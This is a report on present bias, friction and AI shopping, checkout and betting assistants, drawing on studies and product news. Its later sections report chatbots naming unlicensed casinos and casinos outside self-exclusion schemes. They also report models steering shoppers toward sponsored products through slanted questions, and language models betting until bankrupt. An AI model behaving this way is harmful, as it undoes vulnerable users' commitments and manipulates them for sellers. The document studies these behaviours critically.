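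One reason is that many people would have joined anyway, only later. In a comparison reproduced in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of employees hired before automatic enrolment had joined the plan within one month, but 80% had joined within 20 months. Employees also change jobs often, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many decline the automatic increases in their own contributions.

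Perhaps the most telling reason is that people withdraw a large share of their balances when they leave a company. In the 1997 model by Laibson, who also worked on this study, a pension protects savings because it is slow to turn into cash. Changing jobs lets the employee spend the money right away. A default that makes saving easier therefore loses much of its value if the savings become easy to spend a few years later. Choi still considers the overall effect positive, and 0.6% of income is a good result from removing one form.

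### Easy to start and hard to stop

Subscriptions exploit the same inertia for the seller's benefit. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) uses the term for any sale in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, argues in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* that such subscriptions also help customers by lowering transaction costs and preventing interruptions in service. A music subscriber, for example, doesn't have to renew every month.

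In *Selling Subscriptions*, the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used American payment card records for ten popular services to estimate how much sellers gain from customers' inertia. When a bank replaces a customer's card, a subscription often lapses unless the customer enters the new number. Far more people left in those months than in others, which suggests that many had stopped wanting the service but had not got round to cancelling. The economists estimate that this inertia raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service. But entering a card number is also a hassle, and some customers may have let a subscription lapse even though they were happy with it. If so, the departures overstate how many subscriptions were unwanted.

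Some people anticipate being caught by automatic renewal and decline the offer. In an experiment that Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain ran with a European newspaper, readers were roughly a quarter to a third less likely to accept a trial that renewed automatically than one that ended by itself. So automatic renewal also harms people who never subscribe, because they miss a trial they would have liked.

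The British government puts the cost of unwanted subscriptions at £1.6 billion a year, according to Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*. At its average of £14 a month, that is about

£1.6 billion ÷ (£14 × 12) = 9.5 million subscriptions

or 6% of the 155 million in the country. This is the government's estimate in support of its own policy, but even on these figures most subscriptions are wanted. The case for easier cancellation does not depend on the other 94% being mistakes, because a cancel button costs satisfied customers nothing.

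In the United States, the FTC's 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have made cancelling no harder than signing up. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court threw it out because the agency had not completed a required economic analysis. The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The FTC began work on a replacement in March 2026 and is bringing cases under older statutes in the meantime. New York City has had its own click-to-cancel rule since 1 October, TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports.

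Britain plans to require subscription businesses, from 1 January 2027, to give clearer information, send regular reminders and make cancelling easier. Customers would also get 14 days to cancel after a trial or a long contract renews. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* are still a draft and need approval from both Houses of Parliament. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* notes that the rules would cover only new contracts and would exclude telecoms, utilities, insurance and financial services. The unwanted subscriptions behind the £1.6 billion estimate would therefore keep their old terms.

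On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a stricter law, the Digital Fairness Act. Nordqvist's *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial* (2026) reports that businesses would have to remind customers before a free trial turns into a paid subscription and get their active acceptance. The proposal would also ban manipulative design on any trader's website or app, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the member states have agreed to it.

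The two approaches differ in what happens to someone who does nothing. Under the British approach, a procrastinator whose free trial ended would get a reminder and a right to cancel but would keep paying. Under the European approach, the procrastinator would stop paying, but a satisfied customer who missed the message would lose the service.

### Where the prediction holds and where it fails

The present-bias model predicts that removing friction helps people when it makes investment goods easier to obtain and harms them when it does the same for temptation goods. Most of the evidence supports this. Help with forms led more students to complete two years of college, and automatic enrolment raised saving a little. Easier betting raised spending, and faster loans led to more defaults. Making it easier to cancel a subscription, another investment good, also fits the prediction.

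Researchers judge easier betting and borrowing by later debts and defaults, but they mostly judge help with benefits and college by whether people enrolled, and assume that enrolling was good for them. That assumption is safe for food benefits for poor people but less safe for college, which a student can start, pay for and leave without a degree. Nobody has made both betting and applying for benefits easier for the same people, then asked them a year later how each had turned out.

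A purchase's category also depends on how people use it. The German bank customers chose more lottery-like assets on their phones than on other devices, even though buying shares is usually a form of saving, so making it easier should help. A loan is a temptation good because its costs come later, but payday loans seem to have saved some families from foreclosure after natural disasters.

Helping people to save can lead them to borrow. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024), John Beshears and colleagues studied about 160,000 small British employers that had to introduce automatic enrolment on different dates. They found that each extra month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. The pension gain exceeds the added debt by at least £25, but interest on the debt can cancel out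 the pension's growth. If the pension grows by 5% a year and the debt costs 25%, £35 of savings earns £1.75 a year, the same as the interest on £7 of debt. An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no significant increase in debts other than car loans and mortgages, so the British result may not hold everywhere.

Every step of an ordinary purchase can be hard work for someone with a disability. Suppose a grocery order is worth 8 units now and costs 4 later. With β = 0.6, the shopper values it at 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 when deciding whether to buy. A checkout hassle of 2 doesn't stop most shoppers. But if the hassle is 6 for a blind shopper, because the site works badly with the software that reads it aloud, the order's value falls to −0.4, and they give up on groceries that would have left them 4 better off without the hassle. An assistant that takes over the steps helps this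 shopper a great deal, even though shopping is not an investment good.

Safeguards that require effort therefore most burden the people who already struggle with ordinary tasks. A waiting period affects people more evenly. Delaying the grocery order makes it worth 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4 to each shopper when they decide, so both still place it unless one needs the food tonight.

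## What AI assistants have been observed to do

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures impulsive spending, betting or borrowing before and after people start using an AI assistant. Anyone who uses the figures on betting apps, fast loans and one-click ordering to forecast the effects of assistants has to assume that people will respond to assistants in a similar way.

A bank could probably now do the missing study of whether a checkout inside an assistant changes spending. Google added a checkout to its search engine and its assistant, Gemini, in the United States on 15 October 2026. It plans to add Canada, Australia and the UK next, but its plans don't include the European Union (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). A bank with customers in several of these places could compare changes in their spending using difference-in-differences. It would have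 to allow for Black Friday and Christmas, which raise spending by different amounts in different countries.

The closest figure so far comes from a seller, Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that customers who used its shopping assistant, Rufus, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who have nearly decided to buy something have the most reason to ask about it, so much of that gap might exist even without the assistant.

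### Assistants at the checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025. Until then, ChatGPT could suggest products but sent people to a shop's website to pay. The new feature let them press a "Buy" button and confirm the order, address and payment in the chat (Fortune, 2025). Another Fortune (2025) article called it a kind of holy grail for people who want to "go from idea to purchase in seconds". The feature started with American sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and more than a million merchants who use the shop software Shopify were to follow.

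In early March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The article also cites a report that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. People involved in Instant Checkout told Modern Retail, for *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026), that it had not driven sales. On 24 March, OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that merchants would use their own checkouts, because the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough.

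The failure of Instant Checkout is only weak evidence against the idea that people buy more whenever a step is removed, because so few shops took part that most people could not have bought what they were looking for. Many also had an easy alternative, since a shop they had used before might already have their card number.

OpenAI continued to remove friction from an earlier stage of shopping. It advertises that searching and comparing now take seconds instead of hours. This could either curb impulsive wants or encourage them. Someone who can compare products quickly may decide against a bad purchase. But Unal and Park's one-click customers also looked at more products once buying became easier, and an assistant that makes looking easier might lead people to do the same.

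Checkouts inside assistants came back in the autumn of 2026. Google's Universal Cart gathers items from several retailers and tracks price drops, according to Google's announcement, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026). Buyers can pay inside the cart or on the shop's site, according to *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026). In early November, Canadians also became able to pay inside Gemini at shops including lululemon and Shoppers Drug Mart, according to *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026).

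OpenAI tried again on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents, called dots, pay for things. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user checks the items, total and card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. So far, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it.

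| Product | Launched | What the assistant does | What the buyer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | September 2025; dropped March 2026 | Suggests products and shows a "Buy" button | Presses it and confirms order, address and payment |
| Shopify's checkout for browser agents | September 2026 | Fills in the checkout and places the order | Confirms before the order goes through |
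| Google's Universal Cart | October 2026 | Gathers items from several shops and takes payment | Pays in the cart or on the shop's site |
| ChatGPT Wallet | November 2026 | Helps find the items and pays for them | Reviews the purchase and passes a face or fingerprint check |

(The details on Shopify come from Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*.)

All four products keep a confirmation step. Wallet's is mainly meant to prevent fraud, but it also gives the buyer an easy way to decline, which was the feature that worked best in the one sec experiment. That option may be less effective when the buyer asked for the purchase a minute earlier and is waiting to approve it.

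The confirmation may not last. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting people to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, categories or periods they have approved beforehand. Such a limit could be a commitment device, rather than only a permission to spend, if the user cannot raise it on the spot.

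In November 2025, Amazon let customers tell its assistant Rufus to buy an item once the price fell to a level they had chosen, without confirming at the moment of purchase. In the present-bias model, this is safer than one-click ordering because the customer decides in advance. But a customer who loses interest before the price falls has to remember to cancel.

A very large number of people could use these features. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Amazon says Alexa for Shopping, its current assistant, had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, 2026). Neither figure shows how many people have bought anything through an assistant. Amazon's presumably includes people who only asked a product question, such as whether a kettle is dishwasher-safe.

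Sellers are also blocking other companies' agents. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its store in September. United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, and the broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are blocking agents too. Their reasons include preventing fraud and keeping a direct relationship with customers, but the blocks also mean that a customer acting on an impulse has to complete the final step by hand. This protection is incomplete, because Amazon's own assistant works in Amazon's store.

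### What chatbots answered about gambling

In March 2026, the journalists' group Investigate Europe, with partners including the *Guardian*, published a test of seven leading chatbots. Over two weeks, reporters in ten European countries asked the chatbots for recommendations such as the online casinos with the biggest bonuses, or casinos that do not ask for proof of age. The chatbots recommended gambling sites without a European licence in three quarters of their replies (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026, *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*).

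The reporters also asked for casinos outside Gamstop, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme, and all seven chatbots named some. The scheme lets people bar themselves from gambling operators. Operators licensed in Britain must take part, but unlicensed ones do not.

| Chatbot | What the reporters found | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Named unlicensed sites in all ten countries when asked to avoid self-exclusion or identity checks; called casinos without such checks the "Holy Grail" | None |
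| Grok | Named them in all ten countries; presented fewer restrictions as an advantage | None |
| Gemini | Named them in all ten countries; wrote that they "offer more freedom" | None |
| ChatGPT | In Greece, recommended ten casinos that were all on the regulator's blacklist; in Britain, added a warning to its list | It is trained to refuse such requests and did so |
| Copilot | In France, listed ten casinos without identity checks but cited the risk of fraud | It has several layers of protection, and users should check its sources |
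| Le Chat | Routinely promoted illegal sites, including in France, where its maker is based | None |
| Claude | The most likely to avoid naming unlicensed sites | None |

OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave "factual information and lawful alternatives", which is hard to reconcile with the reporters' account. Listing casinos outside the self-exclusion scheme is not a refusal, even if the list is factual and comes with a warning. The warning is unlikely to help much, because people who ask how to get around self-exclusion have usually had plenty of warnings already.

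The answers about self-exclusion matter most here. People who have barred themselves from gambling decided, when calm, that they did not want to bet. If they later ask for a casino that will still take them, they are acting on impulse, and a chatbot that names one undoes their commitment device in one step. The chatbot usually cannot tell whether someone has self-excluded, but the request strongly suggests it, since the scheme does not block anyone who has not joined. Some people ask for other reasons, such as larger bonuses.

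A test like this can prove that a product will do something, but it is much less useful for estimating how often. Peigné and Portocarrero do not give the number of prompts or replies, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the three quarters. The share also depends on the mix of questions, because a request for casinos that skip identity checks will produce more unlicensed names than a request for good bonuses. Real users may seldom ask such questions.

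The test did not compare chatbots with an ordinary search engine. Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, told the reporters that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages to hijack search results, and that chatbots learn from these pages. If so, a search might lead to many of the same casinos. The chatbot would still save the searcher some work by turning the pages into a short list with a recommendation, but nobody has measured how much.

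Nobody seems to have repeated the test, although several of the companies have replaced their models since March. Prem and Kshirsagar found that chatbots supplied links for betting on a Texas election, which suggests that the problem extends beyond casinos and beyond Europe. Their finding also comes from a small set of prompts, so it has much the same limits.

### Messages that people wished they had not sent

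Researchers can avoid the problem of artificial questions by studying logs of real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, published in early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Among other things, they looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to act against their own values, for example by writing a personal message that the user then sends word for word.

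They found a severe risk of this in roughly one conversation in 6,000. Some users had sent a romantic interest or a relative messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to say they regretted it. Some felt the words had not been their own, or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The urge to send an angry or lovesick message is familiar. Finding the right words takes time, and some people calm down or give up while they look for them. An assistant that writes a fluent message in seconds removes that obstacle. It may also help a shy person say something they have wanted to say for years, but people helped in this way have less reason to come back and report it.

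One in 6,000 is rare for any one user. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have

100,000,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17,000

of them daily. This counts conversations with a severe risk, and only some of those end in regret. The logs also miss everyone who regretted a message and never mentioned it to Claude. They cannot show what people would have sent without help, which might have been worse.

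Users' ratings were a poor guide to regret. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried this kind of risk, but when there were signs that they had acted on the assistant's words, their ratings were below average. A company that trains its assistant on immediate ratings would therefore reward some of the help that people later regret.

The study is about messages and beliefs rather than money. Anthropic could in principle look for bets, loans and purchases in the same way, but most of what follows a purchase happens outside the chat.

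### Chatbots with added obstacles

Some researchers have put friction back into chatbots, so far only for writing. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week. Some used an ordinary chatbot that would write text whenever they asked. Others used one that would discuss the topic but would not write for them until their own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it.

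People who had to earn the writing feature relied on it less. Chatbot text made up 27% of their final essays, compared with 47% for people with the ordinary chatbot. But they sent more messages, an average of 7.7 compared with 3.4, so the obstacle did not stop them from using the chatbot. They spent longer on the essay but less time on a second task, checking passages for errors, and total time did not differ significantly between the groups.

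Of the 98 people who unlocked the feature, 52 never used it. Many may have written most of the essay by the time they unlocked it. They are a little like the shoppers who lose interest during a waiting period, except that they had been working on the task in the meantime.

Su and colleagues also tested whether a delay alone would work as well as making people earn the writing feature. Each person in a fourth group got the feature after waiting as long as someone in the earn-it group had, regardless of what they had written. Chatbot text made up 25% of their essays, so the delay seems to have worked about as well as the requirement. But 34 of the 94 people in this group never got the feature, 14 of them because a timer failed. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random.

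People can also come to see obstacles as a nuisance and learn to work around them. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with six chatbots designed to be awkward to use. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once, and a third replied only with questions.

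All six made people feel that the writing was more their own, but all six also took longer, on average, than writing without AI. The task took about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. The minimum was supposed to encourage thinking, but one participant reached it by padding prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another by pasting in the chatbot's earlier answers.

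The same could happen with an assistant that asks people to type a reason before it places a bet. After a few evenings, people might type only "because I want to". A delay is harder to get around, although people can switch assistants to avoid it. Nobody seems to have tested either obstacle on an assistant that spends money, and essay writers in a paid study have little in common with someone chasing a loss.

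### A question that favours the seller

Whether an assistant that asks questions before buying is safer than one that buys at once depends on who decides what it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated a shopping assistant with two products on offer, one of them sponsored. The assistant asked the simulated shopper one question, and a separate program, which had no information about the sponsorship, then chose a product based on the answer.

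In one of Li's examples, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. Pair B is more comfortable, and pair A is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and the shopper truthfully answers comfort and gets pair B. But the third feature, which the assistant never mentioned, matters about three times as much to this shopper as comfort does. On Li's scale, pair A is worth 0.76 to them and pair B 0.525.

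Li compared three instructions to an assistant across 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the program chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The figure was still 40% when the assistant was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the assistant was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength but not its rival's. This slanted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

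The middle result is somewhat reassuring, because a mild commercial incentive did not slant the questions by itself. But it covers only one model and a very simple choice, and no real shoppers took part. The slanted version would also be hard for a shopper to notice. When another model reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations, it rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It flagged the questions as one-sided only when it assessed them separately.

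*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), as summarised by Li, reports two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to pick them than ordinary placement in search results did. The chatbot users were not significantly more likely than the search users to give up their book for a dollar. So the chatbot changed what people chose without a clear sign of regret, though a dollar is a crude test of that. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether an assistant leads people to buy things when they would otherwise have bought nothing.

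### When the model places the bets

Someone might hand their betting to an agent in the hope that it will be more disciplined than they are. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, give a reason to be careful. They had six language models play a simulated slot machine with a starting balance of $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the player lost an average of

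1 − 0.3 × 3 = 10%

of every bet. The best strategy was to stop at once.

When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. After a single loss, models that could choose their bets increased the share of their balance they bet by 58% on average. With fixed bets, that share rose by only 10%, because the balance had shrunk.

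Larger bets were only part of the reason. In a further experiment with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps to it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

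The damage came from choosing again after a loss. The models may be imitating how people write about gambling, or treating an invitation to play as an instruction to keep playing. Lee and colleagues do not suggest that the models feel cravings. Part of the gap also arises because the model often declined to bet at all when the stake was fixed, and because one lost $70 bet is an obvious point to stop. But three other models went bankrupt more often when they could choose the bet, even when the maximum was only $10.

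In a second game, asking models to set their own profit target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised the target as they played. Telling them to maximise their expected winnings reduced the harm from letting them choose freely.

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones might refuse to play a losing game. Nobody had to pay for the models' losses. The study is still relevant to services like Sire, whose agents already place bets automatically. Stake limits that customers set in advance would protect them from their own impulses and the agent's mistakes.

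### What people say they would hand over

Assistants can remove a friction only if people let them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do if it could do the whole task. Each person considered one task from each of nine parts of life. For personal finance, 17.0% would hand over the entire task and 18.7% none of it. People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate emotional support.

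Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". This respondent seems to want the kind of confirmation step that ChatGPT Wallet has now and may later drop. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or similar control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some people may have taken approval for granted, but the survey doesn't show that most would miss it.

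The reluctant people may not stay reluctant. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than those who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and other differences. Trying AI may make people less reluctant, or people who were willing from the start may have tried it first. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. The difference was also small, about a sixth of a step on a five-step scale.

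People's worries also seem to have little influence on what they would delegate. Respondents who were more concerned about privacy wanted about as much automation as everyone else, once the researchers accounted for other factors. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 poll in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, yet ChatGPT alone now has 1.2 billion weekly users. The comparison is loose, because most of those users live outside the United States and some Americans avoid AI, but worry has clearly not prevented wide use.

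Nobody has followed the same people to see whether they later delegate what they said they would not. People could also end up delegating less than they said they would. Instant Checkout, for example, attracted plenty of excitement in 2025, but hardly anyone used it.

Surveys are particularly unreliable for measuring impulsive wants because people usually answer them when calm, and Loewenstein's work suggests that calm people underestimate how strong their next craving will be. Someone who says in a survey that they would never let an AI handle their money may still ask it to place a bet during a match.

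## How an AI assistant should treat friction

When a user asks to place a bet in the middle of a match, the assistant can place it, ask about it, hold it until morning or decline. Each option gives the final decision to someone different: the user during the match, the same user on a calmer day, the company that built the assistant, or a legislature. Evidence about betting apps and slow loans helps predict the effects of each option, but it can't settle who should decide.

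### Doing what the user asks

The simplest rule is that an assistant should carry out any lawful request. An adult who walks into a betting shop doesn't have to justify the bet to the clerk, and shouldn't have to justify it to software either. Users also know things the assistant doesn't, such as whether £200 is their food money or what they set aside for a weekend's fun. Gul and Pesendorfer's standard also supports this rule, since it counts a restriction as an improvement only if the person would choose it.

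OpenAI has come close to this rule in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wanted models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into one of several listed categories (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples of harmful instructions were requests for help with self-harm or violence.

People give conflicting instructions at different times. Someone might tell an assistant, "Don't let me bet more than £50 a week," and then ask on Saturday to bet £200. Both requests are lawful, but an assistant that always follows the newest instruction can never enforce the limit. Someone who favours obedience therefore still has to decide which instruction the assistant should follow, and choosing the latest is no more neutral than choosing the one given in advance. The demand for screen-time limits shows that such conflicts are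 realistic.

### Serving what the user would endorse on reflection

Companies train assistants largely on people's immediate reactions. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and the model learns to produce more answers like it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works for summaries and code but fails when the best answer is one the user doesn't want to hear. Its example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply each time. Repeated for weeks, it keeps the person from facing the facts, but a rater who sees only one reply wouldn't notice.

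One proposal is for every provider to offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks later, such as whether they regretted what they did. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would start with a nudge, and would move to a challenge or suggest outside help only if the stakes were higher. It would explain any objection in terms of the user's stated goals, and the user could always overrule it.

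Anderson and colleagues limit their proposal to emotional support and everyday guidance. A transfer to a betting account is hard to place in their categories, because it looks like an errand for the concierge but may be the kind of problem someone would want the coach for.

The obvious complaint is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues compare a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child's demands for candy, but a user with a betting account is an adult who didn't ask the assistant to act as a parent. They answer that people would choose the mode and could leave it at any time, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people.

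That answer makes the proposal easier to accept but less useful. As with spending limits, the people who most need a coach may never switch it on, and anyone who does can switch it off when a craving comes. Some users of the phone app one sec seem to switch it off on Fridays. A mode that takes a day to leave would protect people better but would be somewhat more paternalistic.

An assistant can also misjudge what its user would endorse. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how well a model can learn people's preferences from what they write and from what they choose. Their 267 American participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to check the agent's predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices correctly when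 it had seen the old ones and 71% when it had only the written instructions. The gap comes to

(0.74 − 0.71) × 13 ≈ 0.4 choices out of 13

Just two past choices predicted people as well as written instructions did. When people had to pick one of the two methods, they did no better than chance at identifying the one that predicted them better.

So even in a simple game with the odds shown, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time. A newer model might do better, but people aren't fully consistent, so no model could get every choice right. The larger problem is that Ellis and Huang tested how well the model predicted people's choices, and someone with a gambling problem may predictably choose what they want to stop choosing. If a man has bet on 20 of the last 30 nights, he will probably want to bet tonight, but his only request for help may be a note he wrote in January. For impulsive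 wants, written instructions may therefore be a better guide than past choices, even if past choices predict behaviour more accurately.

Asking the user doesn't fully solve this, because the wording of a question affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die. Likewise, the same person could say yes to "Shall I send the £200?" and no to "Do you want to gamble another £200 of your savings?" Later approval is imperfect evidence too, because research they cite shows that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

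To make fewer mistakes, an assistant would need to know a lot about its user. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a well-being mode could look for signs such as lost sleep, disrupted work or growing dependence on the assistant. They want data collection to be voluntary and minimal, and they point out that companies already train on engagement measures that nobody audits. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, warns that an agent with access to someone's purchases, calendar and email could use that knowledge to manipulate them. A record of when someone is likely to bet against their better judgement would help a bookmaker time its offers as well as helping an assistant choose when to pause.

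### Owing the user loyalty

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, worry less about users' impulses than about whom the assistant works for. Under the law of agency, a person who acts for a client generally owes them a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests first. An estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, since one wants a low price and the other a high one. Owens and Law, who work at the policy group Groundwork Collaborative, want AI agents to meet the same standard. An agent asked for a flight would have to find the cheapest one that fits the traveller's plans, even if another airline paid the developer a commission.

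Owens and Law cite a study from the University of Washington and Princeton that tested how models behave when they have ads to serve. In most cases the models steered users to the more expensive sponsored product, even at twice the price of an identical alternative. They also recommended sponsored payday loans. Owens and Law add that Walmart's customers spend about 35% more when they use its assistant, Sparky. That figure is weak evidence, because people planning a big shop have more reason to ask for help, but the study tested the conflict of interest directly.

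Companies may reply that nobody can guarantee the loyalty of a system that nobody fully understands. Owens and Law think this is a reason not to release the agent, rather than a reason not to regulate it. Demanding a guarantee would go too far, since human advisers sometimes betray their clients too. But their argument is fair when companies won't even test for favouritism, which the study shows they can do.

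Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on a similar idea called "loyalty by design". According to Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*, agents should disclose their incentives, manage conflicts of interest and let users take their preferences to another agent. Developers should also judge agents by measurable outcomes for consumers. Consumer Reports runs its own AI adviser, so it benefits if people want independent ones, but disclosure and outside measurement would be just as useful from a rival.

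Loyalty requires an assistant to put the user's interests ahead of the seller's, but it doesn't settle what to do when what the user wants now conflicts with what they will want later. An agent could satisfy Owens and Law's flight standard by finding the bookmaker with the best odds and placing a bet that the user will regret. But if a client rang at midnight to cash in a pension for a poker game, a good human adviser would probably tell them what they stood to lose, then follow the instruction if they insisted. Loyalty is therefore a better reason for an assistant to give one honest warning than to refuse.

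This position also costs companies the most, because an assistant that talks people out of purchases earns less from advertising and commissions. That is why Owens and Law want a legal duty instead of relying on promises.

### Keeping effort because it is good for people

Psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) give a different reason to keep friction. In *Against frictionless AI*, they argue that moderate difficulty helps people learn and makes what they do more meaningful. They cite experiments in which adding friction to a pointless task increased people's sense that it had a purpose. In other experiments, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text written with AI help. The benefit peaks at moderate difficulty because too much overwhelms people and too little leaves them with nothing to be proud of.

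They raise the best objection themselves, which is that washing machines and spellcheckers save effort too and nobody wants to give them up. They reply that those tools remove tedious work that teaches people little, whereas AI can also take over the thinking that makes people good at something.

The argument that people learn from doing the work themselves is convincing for a student's essay but much less so for a purchase. Scrolling through hundreds of betting markets teaches a bettor little worth knowing. It protects people because it puts them off, and any other nuisance would work as well. A benefit application is also tedious, and the applicant loses nothing if an assistant fills it in. The useful test is whether the user would be worse off if somebody else did the work. The answer is yes for learning a language and no for a betting slip or a benefit form. For managing a household budget,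 it depends on whether the user already knows how.

Zohar and colleagues would draw a similar line by stage of life. They think older people who have already learned to persevere can use AI to save time, but young people should struggle first. They also think it would be cruel to deny AI companions to isolated old people. But age is a crude measure for an assistant to use, because a rule based on it would slow down a capable 19-year-old and do nothing for a 50-year-old who has just become responsible for the family's money.

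### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, borrowing from several of these positions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. It organised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

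*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the spec defines human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". A new subsection of the spec covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what the user wants. This gives a model some reason to consider January's note about gambling. But the definition of agency supports both placing the late-night bet and pausing first, because placing it strengthens the user's ability to act and a pause may strengthen their ability to choose.

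The guidance on consequential actions is older. OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Agents should stay within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. They should also prefer reversible steps, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes OpenAI's note that the October rewrite revised the guidance on side effects.

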